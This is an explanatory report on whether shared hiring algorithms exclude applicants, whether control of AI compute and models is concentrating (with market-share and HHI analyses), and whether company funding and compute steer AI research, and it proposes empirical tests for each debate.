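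Critics could answer that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that this depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared one is certain to exclude that group completely, while a mixture may not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident. This is possible because 90 algorithms don't all have to rank people last for them to lose every job. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different person it ranked first. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

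They give more weight to the objection that a shared system stops searching for overlooked talent. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rate her as a poor candidate and stop showing it, so the mistake is never discovered. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate information made better choices overall than firms that shared one equally good source. A single algorithm that pooled everyone's information did better still, though they concede that it may not be practical to build.

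The point about fixed jobs is a strong reply to anyone who expects monoculture to raise unemployment. It applies less well when the number of people chosen isn't fixed. For example, several film festivals can give their prizes to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

It also leaves open how long particular people stay out of work. Hedden and Raghavan's models assume that everyone applies everywhere, whereas people in the pymetrics data submitted 1.24 applications on average. Someone rejected by five companies because of the same stored test results may search for months while an equally good applicant finds work in weeks, even if total employment stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this is possible, but see no clear reason to expect it more under a shared algorithm than under many different ones.

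### What evidence could settle, and what it could not

The empirical question is whether a shared vendor makes equally qualified applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere, and whether those applicants then stay out of work longer. Researchers would need to follow the same applicants across employers, link their applications to later employment records, and measure their ability independently of the vendor, such as with a practical test of the work. Employers adopt and drop vendors at different times, which creates the kind of natural experiment that Hedden and Raghavan call for. If the critics are right, repeated rejection among equally able applicants should rise when employers in the same field move to one vendor and fall when they leave it, whereas no change would mean the shared vendor is not the cause.

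Most of these records are privately held, so Bommasani's team suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right to access them, as the European Union has done for data from very large online platforms.

Agreement on the numbers would not settle the moral question. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the field study, argues that people rejected everywhere by a shared system could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would reject fewer people everywhere. She suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening, and she sees being considered by a human as an opportunity in itself. Hedden and Raghavan think who gets the job is mostly what matters. They compare a rejected applicant to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance at the championship when the season began.

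Hedden and Raghavan also disagree with the philosopher John Broome, who holds that someone with a slightly weaker claim to a good should still have some chance of receiving it. On his view, an algorithm that always rejected the second-best applicant could treat her unfairly even if it made no mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan think that fairness may simply require giving the job to the best applicant.

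## Is control over AI concentrating?

Employers are more likely to use the same model if only a few companies can supply models. Critics who study the political economy of AI expect this concentration to get worse, because they think each advance entrenches the companies that already dominate the industry.

Entrenchment is a stronger claim than concentration. It predicts that the largest firms' combined share will grow or stay high, and that the same firms will hold it. If one company made 80% of sales this year and a different one made 80% next year, the market would be highly concentrated, but neither company would be entrenched.

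The claim also needs a separate test for each layer of the industry. Some companies buy chips and run data centres, developers use that computing power to train models, and distributors offer the models to users through cloud services, search engines and office software. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, while the leading model developer has changed repeatedly. Researchers know much less about distribution.

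### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. It runs from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2025 Amazon had 30% of the global cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares contribute 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469 points to the HHI. The other 37% of the market adds almost nothing if hundreds of small firms share it, and at most 459 points if no firm in that group is larger than Google.

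The HHI for cloud computing was therefore between 1,469 and 1,928. A market of between five and seven equal-sized firms would have a similar score (10,000 divided by the number of firms). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, gives the cloud market an HHI of 1,410, presumably based on slightly different market shares, and describes this as moderate concentration.

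The score also depends on what researchers count. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships between organisations and found an HHI of only 540 for computing and hardware and 360 for models. It acknowledges that using revenue would probably give higher figures. When only relationships are counted, a chip company with one enormous customer counts the same as a start-up with one small customer.

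### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. Nvidia, which sells most of them, discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the five companies using analysts' estimates, which it checks against the companies' capital spending. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and converts all the chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on peak speed.

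The five companies buy only a little over half of Nvidia's AI chips, so their 71% share depends heavily on the chips that Google and Amazon design. Epoch AI expects some of Google's chips to go to outside customers such as Anthropic, which could lower that share.

The estimate uses peak speed, which is an imperfect guide to real performance. The data do not cover every owner, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. The estimate also follows the same five companies throughout, including Oracle, which became a major buyer only during this period. The increase might be smaller if the estimate used the five largest owners at each date instead. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers outside the top five grew faster than its sales to those five, so the top five's share may not keep rising.

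The five companies' 71% share is also less concentrated than it may sound. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total. If the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI.

Chip design is far more concentrated. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The estimate excludes the processors that Google and Amazon design, so it overstates Nvidia's share of total computing power.

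### Who uses it

The companies that own the most chips do not always develop the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
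|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how these companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The five developers' medians add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the time, which would give the five developers 38% of the total. If new chips take six months to install rather than three, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to about half.

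Use of computing power may concentrate further. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and keep growing by a third more than everyone else each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The projection is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes the two companies can keep raising enough money.

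It is hard to say whether owners have power over the developers who rent from them. A developer that depends on one cloud provider is in a weak position, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed contracts with several. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from a direct competitor, xAI, now part of SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

### A forecast of natural monopoly

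For AI models, researchers can compare an early forecast of market concentration with what happened. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models would have a "tendency towards natural monopoly". A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10. One company with 100 million users has an average cost of $20 per user. If two companies each train a model and split those users equally, the average cost is $30.

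Vipra and Korinek, writing when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, also thought newcomers would struggle to get enough data, talent and computing power. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

A year later, the lead had gone. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 14 companies with models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The scores translate into the chance that model A beats model B:

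P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>)

OpenAI's best model scored 50 points higher than the fifth-ranked developer's, so people would prefer its answer only 57% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 18 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

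Korinek and Vipra acknowledged the "stark contrast" with their first draft but kept the argument. They pointed out that search engines and social networks also went through years of fierce competition before a few winners emerged. They added that a developer with better internal models could use them to build the next generation faster and pull further ahead.

Without a date, such a forecast is hard to refute, because any period of competition could come before the shake-out. The revised paper suggests a way to test it by considering whether the cost of competing at the frontier will grow faster than the market. If the industry earns $30 billion a year before development costs and staying at the frontier costs $10 billion, there is room for three companies. If the cost triples while earnings double, there is room for two. If earnings grow faster than costs and the number of leading developers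 still falls, something else must be driving concentration.

Sales spread out more slowly than technical ability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. These three shares contribute 2,470 points to the HHI. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and if the two count as one supplier, the figure is 4,810. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have invested in Anthropic, so an index that treats every developer as independent may underestimate concentration.

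### Turnover among models

More recent evidence mostly confirms the 2024 revision. According to an OECD brief, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers whose models offered the best quality for their price rose from two to eight, and models typically held that position for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

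The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and says that data on market shares are hard to obtain. A developer at the frontier has a competitive product, but may not have many customers.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what customers do. It uses records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point. The ten most popular models in December accounted for around 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

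Some of this turnover happened within companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users almost one for one from the company's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. A ranking of models can therefore change completely while the same company keeps its customers. Nearly all the new developers in 2025 offered open models, which anyone can download and run. The number of companies selling closed models had stayed at ten since April.

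Firms could switch between AI models, but switching was limited. On Microsoft's cloud, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, so Demirer's team think they were mainly experimenting.

Concentration was also much higher within particular uses than overall. This matters because a hospital looking for a medical model gains little from strong competition in role-playing chatbots. The HHI on OpenRouter was nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The overall HHI can be lower than the HHI for any single use. If one company had all the translation work, another had all the programming work, and the two markets were the same size, each would score 10,000 but the combined market only 5,000.

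OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, who can switch models more easily than most people. Its figures do not cover consumers who use ChatGPT directly. Three of the paper's four authors also worked for Amazon or Microsoft.

*Artificial Intelligence* reports that by July 2026 the largest supplier on OpenRouter had only 19% of the traffic, and the HHI was near 1,150. Traffic was much more concentrated by country. Chinese open models had about 66% and American developers 33%, which gives an HHI of about 5,400. Revenue shares would probably be different again, because open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar quality in 2025. If the Chinese models were a tenth of the price of the American ones, two-thirds of the traffic would bring them only about a sixth of the revenue.

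### 851,000 open models

Open models should weaken entrenchment, because a company that downloads one no longer needs its developer's permission to use it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tested whether power over these models is spread out. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. To exclude automated software that keeps fetching old models, they counted one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, only downloads within a year of release.

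Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and independent developers adapted image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, also fell, but it began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, took 14% of downloads of recent models. Longpre and colleagues suggest that concentration moves in cycles, with each technical breakthrough opening the market until new leaders emerge.

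This is evidence against entrenchment, because the companies at the top in 2025 were not those at the top in 2021. It is weaker evidence about influence, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a hobbyist may download twenty and use none. Developers' shares also depend on who gets credit for downloads of adapted models. Groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and crediting these to the original developers makes their share much larger. Longpre's team consider both ways of assigning credit valid. They also think downloads are more reliable than OpenRouter's figures, though several members of the team work for Hugging Face.

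### Distribution

A company with an average model can still beat its competitors if it controls how people reach a model. Office software may come with an assistant already installed, and a phone may have a default chatbot that few owners change. The OECD lists exclusive partnerships, default settings and bundling among the main risks in distribution, but gives no figures for how often they determine which model people use.

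In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas reviewed predictions they had made in March 2024. They concluded that they had been right to worry about computing power, but that models had become "notably more competitive than we anticipated". They now pay more attention to assistants that learn about their users. Someone who has spent two years telling a chatbot about her work cannot easily take that history to a competitor, so she may stay even if a better model appears.

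Researchers could test this by giving a random group of users a simple way to transfer their conversation history and measuring how many more of them switch assistants compared with other users. If the difference is very small, stored history is not what keeps users from switching. A similar experiment could vary which assistant is preinstalled on a device.

Some exclusive arrangements have loosened. For most of the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, customers could get OpenAI's models only from OpenAI or Microsoft. Amazon's cloud has since begun to offer them, and Microsoft's cloud now sells Anthropic's models.

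### Why the layers differ

Computing power and models have different barriers to entry. A new model developer can rent chips, hire people from established companies and build on published research or open models, while a new cloud provider needs data centres, electricity and huge amounts of capital. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD, and forecasts for 2026 put the figure at $660 billion.

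Switching models is also easier than switching chips. A programmer using a service like OpenRouter can change models with little effort, but moving away from Nvidia's chips can mean rewriting code that depends on CUDA, proprietary software that works only with Nvidia's hardware.

Political economists can argue that competition between models does not threaten the companies that own the infrastructure. The owners collect rent whichever developer is ahead, and some also hold shares in the developers. On this view, competition helps the owners because it keeps demand for their chips high and stops any one customer from becoming too powerful.

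People who are less worried can reply that concentrated ownership has not yet stopped new developers from entering or prices from falling. Industries with high fixed costs often have few firms, and five large companies competing for customers are far from a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek also noted that if concentration reduces competitive pressure, developers might release products more slowly and spend more on safety.

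Both sides accept roughly the same figures but disagree about whether the owners can use their position to raise prices, exclude competitors or influence governments. More precise estimates of market share are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

### From ownership to power

Foreclosure occurs when a company denies its competitors something they need, such as chips or access to customers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products. It could do so through lower prices, earlier access to chips or bundling.

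Suppose a cloud provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from renting chips to an independent developer. Refusing to renew the contract makes financial sense only if it would raise the profit from the provider's own models by more than $2 billion a year. If the developer can rent elsewhere, the provider loses the income and gains almost nothing. Evidence of foreclosure would include independent developers waiting longer or paying more for the same chips than the provider's own AI division. The agreement between Anthropic and xAI suggests the opposite, although Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

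Profit margins are another possible sign of concentration. If a provider rents out a chip for $3 an hour and its costs are $2, its margin is 33%. If the price rises by 30% to $3.90 and costs stay the same, the margin becomes 49%. Prices for chip time rose by about 30% in early 2026, but Epoch AI attributes this mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Owners who wanted to raise prices by restricting supply would also be unlikely to increase their investment so quickly. A better test would be whether margins stay high after supply catches up with demand.

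Low prices for models are also inconclusive, because they may reflect real competition or large companies selling at a loss until weaker competitors give up. In the second case, prices should rise after those competitors leave, and newcomers should find it hard to enter. Bologa cites the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who argue that market power in AI both raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of the workers it displaces. The fall in model prices suggests that this has not happened in the model market so far, but it is not evidence about the profits of chip makers.

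Claims about political power need different evidence, because a company's share of the world's chips does not show whether it can change a law. Researchers could examine whether governments weaken rules after a large owner threatens to cancel a data centre or withdraw a service, and whether they treat smaller companies that make similar demands the same way. Companies can also gain influence by lobbying and by funding academic research. The OECD warns that countries that import most of their AI may be more exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls.

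### What regulators have found

Competition authorities have mostly identified risks rather than proved abuses. Korinek and Vipra report that in July 2024, American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement raising concerns about control of key inputs and about partnerships between AI companies.

The EU has gone furthest on cloud computing. In June 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra obligations on very large platforms. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, but that the two were the largest cloud providers in the EU. The Commission also argued that they attract much of the growing demand for AI infrastructure, according to Aristegui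 Noticias' *Bruselas endurece el control sobre Amazon y Microsoft por sus servicios* (2026).

That finding concerns the companies' importance to the market, and a company can be named a gatekeeper without proof that it has abused its position. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that a final decision was in draft. On 4 December, however, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026) still described new obligations as a possibility.

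Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face may provide a more direct test of foreclosure. The purchase would give the dominant chip designer control of the main website for open models. According to Bologa, the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's hardware, and European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other companies' chips. Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million is too low to trigger an automatic EU review. Europe's highest court is due to rule in December 2026 on whether the European Commission could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of the start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold.

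If the deal goes ahead, outsiders can check Nvidia's promise. Before the purchase, they could count how many of the site's most popular models run well on competitors' chips, then repeat the count every few months. A decline not seen on other sites would support the critics, and a stable count over several years would weigh against them.

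## Do company money and computing power steer AI research?

Companies that own computing power may also gain influence over science, since they can decide which researchers get to use it. Critics make three claims: companies hold most of the resources that AI research needs, resources determine who gets published and cited, and company money changes what researchers study or find. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a university laboratory with four chips could be unable to compete in building large models and still choose its own research questions, so unequal resources alone don't show that companies steer research.

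### The compute divide

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) gave the name "compute divide" to the gap in computing power between large technology firms and less prestigious universities. They dated it from 2012, when the winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, showed that neural networks trained on graphics processors (GPUs) could beat other methods. Few researchers had expected this result, so Ahmed and Wahed treated it as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, which the new method had hardly affected, to estimate how many AI papers each type of institution would have published without the 2012 breakthrough.

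Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

The comparison controls for trends that affected all of computer science, but it does not isolate the effect of computing power. The breakthrough also raised the value of private datasets and the salaries of people who understood neural networks, and large firms had an advantage in both. Computing power also has a hard time explaining the gains of the top universities, since elite universities lacked it too, according to Ahmed and Wahed. They suggest that these universities supplied trained scientists to joint projects with firms, which would mean that talent also mattered.

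### What academics can use

Companies now build nearly all of the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI chose the models by hand, partly for state-of-the-art performance, so the list favours organisations that can afford very large models.

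Information about individual academics is older. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on a survey from April 2024. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that survey, which asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing power they could use. A typical respondent could have four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. The team recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to answer.

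Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academics could do with so few chips. Pythia-1B's developers had trained the small language model on 64 GPUs for three days. The team estimated that, with better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using less than half the total GPU time. A version about seven times larger would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs.

An earlier survey casts doubt on whether chips are the main constraint. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey answered by 533 American AI researchers. Of these, 90% said specialised knowledge or talent had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy computing power first. Academics did not report using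 significantly fewer GPU-hours than industry researchers, though an hour on an old chip provides less computation than an hour on a new one.

Most of these responses came in before ChatGPT was released. The team chose academics from those who had published in leading journals and conferences, so it missed people who couldn't publish there because they lacked chips. A researcher who had given up on large models could also truthfully report having enough computing power for the projects she chose. The heaviest users of computing power worried more about future access than other respondents did.

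Universities also differ greatly from one another. Allen and Taufer report that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with PhD programmes recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. Between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users of shared national computing systems. Critics who blame companies for the whole compute divide would need a separate explanation for this gap between universities.

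### Do more chips bring more citations?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether computing power brings influence. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce papers with more citations. Citations were modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to their combined speed.

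Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the computing capacity each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. That fifth would have received about 20% of the citations if hardware made no difference, so it had a small advantage. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, after adjusting for conference and team size, ten times the capacity was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher.

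The results differ partly because Hao's team averaged citations over each institution's papers, which makes a weak association look strong. Suppose computing power explains 1% of the variation in citations between papers, and luck explains the other 99%. Every paper at an institution has the same computing power, but luck varies from paper to paper. If each institution publishes 50 papers, averaging divides the variation due to luck by 50 and leaves the variation due to computing power unchanged:

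1 ÷ (1 + 99/50) = 0.34

Computing power now explains about a third of the differences between institutions, although its effect on each paper is the same as before.

Hao's team also adjusted for few other factors. Their papers come from both machine-learning and language conferences, and the machine-learning papers generally received more citations. If those papers also used more computing power, the choice of conference would create some of the correlation. Well-equipped institutions may also have better-known researchers. When Chen's team adjusted for authors' and institutions' earlier citations, among other things, the advantage from ten times more capacity fell only slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.7 in the papers with complete data.

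The result also depends on how success is measured. In Chen's data, ten times more capacity was associated with 61% more citations on average, despite the small rise in rank. A few papers with thousands of citations can raise the average without affecting the typical paper. Among the best-equipped fifth of papers, 14.5% reached the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. Critics who care about who sets the direction of the field could reasonably give these rare successes more weight than the typical paper. Neither team claims to have shown cause and effect, and Hao and colleagues write that more GPUs do "not inherently lead to higher research impact".

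Both studies depend on what authors chose to report. Only about one in six of the papers in Hao's study gave the number of GPUs, and 46% of the authors whose answers the team could check against their papers had used more than they reported. Projects that laboratories never started for lack of chips are a bigger problem, because they leave no papers to count. The nearest evidence comes from 613 papers that were rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, or withdrawn by their authors. These used somewhat less computing power on average than accepted papers, but the distributions were very similar.

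A lottery for computing time would give a better answer. According to Allen and Taufer, the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run a permanent national AI research resource. If the centre assigned some of its computing time at random among equally rated applications, researchers could compare the winners' later publications and citations with the losers'. If the losers did just as well on both, that would count against the claim that computing power decides who succeeds, at least for the amounts of computing time assigned.

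### Company-funded papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding directly, using the funders that researchers thank in their papers. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, so its company-funded group is broader than Big Tech. The table covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

| | Company funding | Only public or non-profit funding | No funding reported |
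|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Share of references to the ten main fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of the work cited (years) | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 |

The difference in median citations is large. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups, but these percentages are misleading because each group had a different threshold. The threshold was the group's h-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893 because the publicly funded group was larger.

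The paper's other two headline findings are weaker. Company-funded papers cited company-funded work about two percentage points more than average, which Gnewuch and Ruas call insularity, but publicly funded and unfunded papers cited work in their own categories even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers' preference for recent work amounts to about three months, and could arise if companies fund more research in fast-moving fields.

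Even the gap in citations has explanations other than steering. Companies publish tools such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta that researchers cite whenever they use it. They can also choose to fund people whose work already attracts attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations. They interpret this as explaining 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, less than 2%.

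Companies look more involved in AI research when studies count authors' employers instead of funders. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28% of 58,687 papers about language processing had at least one author with a company affiliation, as did more than a third of those from 2024. They class all of these papers as having a conflict of interest, which they define as an interest that could make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. They did not test whether these papers reached different conclusions, so their figures measure only the opportunity for influence. They note that the field's main association does not require authors to declare such conflicts at its conferences, and suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

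### What influential papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) coded the values in 100 highly cited papers and found that performance was the most common. According to *Automating Ambiguity*, it also found that none of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled to 79%, and the share with ties to big technology companies rose more than fivefold to 58%.

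These trends fit the claim that companies spread their values through the field, but they would also appear if the field had always valued performance and attracted companies for that reason. One test would be to compare the values in papers with and without company ties, but this is difficult because company and university ties overlap. Of the later papers, 81% had ties to universities, so at least 60% had ties to both. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises earlier work that found industrial and joint research concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, but this could also result from companies joining the areas where their methods worked best.

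Some AI safety researchers have taken up this critique. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the coding study as a sign that AI researchers may produce more evidence of benefits than of harms. They also report that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers could reasonably want to know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the article's argument is wrong or that the article would have been different without them.

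### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The clearest measurement of a difference in topics comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

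Collaboration was the most common tie, and some readers will think that having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee is a weak reason to suspect a study of Facebook. But public records are incomplete, showing only 14% of the years of company funding that the team found on the CVs of academics who had edited these papers.

The team then sorted the papers into five topics by their shared references. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the papers on each topic would have had them. This was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and rarer in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Critics had predicted this pattern, because research on users' choices threatens a platform less than research on its design.

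### Selection or influence?

Bak-Coleman's team acknowledge that they cannot tell what caused the pattern. Company ties may have changed what researchers studied, or companies may have supported people who were already studying users. In the second case, a researcher who had always run experiments on false headlines would keep doing the same work after getting a grant from Meta.

A company can shift a field's focus by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes topic or writes anything dishonest. Suppose 50 researchers study users and 50 study platform design, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of those who study users, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The field now produces 90 papers a year on users and 50 on design, so the share on users has risen from 50% to 64%. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor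 and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection" and argues that it has lasting effects, because funded researchers publish more and rise to senior positions.

It is also possible that the money makes no difference. If the company chose those 20 researchers because they were already publishing three papers a year, the correlation between funding and topic would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the researchers would have studied, and how much they would have published, without the money.

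### The evidence from medicine

Critics often take medicine as their model because medical researchers have compared the findings of company-funded studies with those of other studies. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review by Andreas Lundh and others in which company-funded drug studies tended to favour the sponsor's product. They also cite a study in which clinical trials were more likely to report positive results when the lead investigators had financial ties to companies. In nutrition science, articles with only industry funding were about seven times as likely as articles with none to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

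Medical trials suit this comparison because many are designed to answer the same question, such as whether a drug works better than a placebo, and the sponsor clearly prefers one answer. Selection is a problem here too, since a company may pay only for trials of drugs it already expects to work. Most AI papers introduce a new method or dataset, so there is often no independent study of the same question to compare them with.

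Choices in the analysis can also favour a sponsor. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team point out that Meta researchers once counted a benefit to well-being as statistically significant at p < 0.1. In a later study of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside academics, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, so they reported no significant effect. Under the looser threshold of the earlier study, the corrected result would have counted as significant. The correction is good practice, though, and the different teams may simply have had different habits.

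To test for biased findings in AI research, researchers could choose questions where companies clearly prefer one answer, such as whether chatbots make their users lonelier or whether a safety filter resists attack. They would collect every study of each question and have readers classify the conclusions without knowing who wrote or funded the studies. If studies with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to companies than independent studies using similar methods, AI research would show the same pattern as medical research.

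Changes of topic need a different design. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. Since the whole field may change direction in the meantime, a comparison group is necessary, such as people who narrowly missed getting the same company grant:

effect of funding = (funded researchers after − before) − (near misses after − before)

Suppose the share of papers about harms falls from 30% to 18% among funded researchers and from 30% to 25% among those who narrowly missed funding. The estimated effect of funding would be −7 percentage points. If companies only select researchers by topic, without influencing their work, the funded group should have a lower share from the start, and both groups should change by the same amount.

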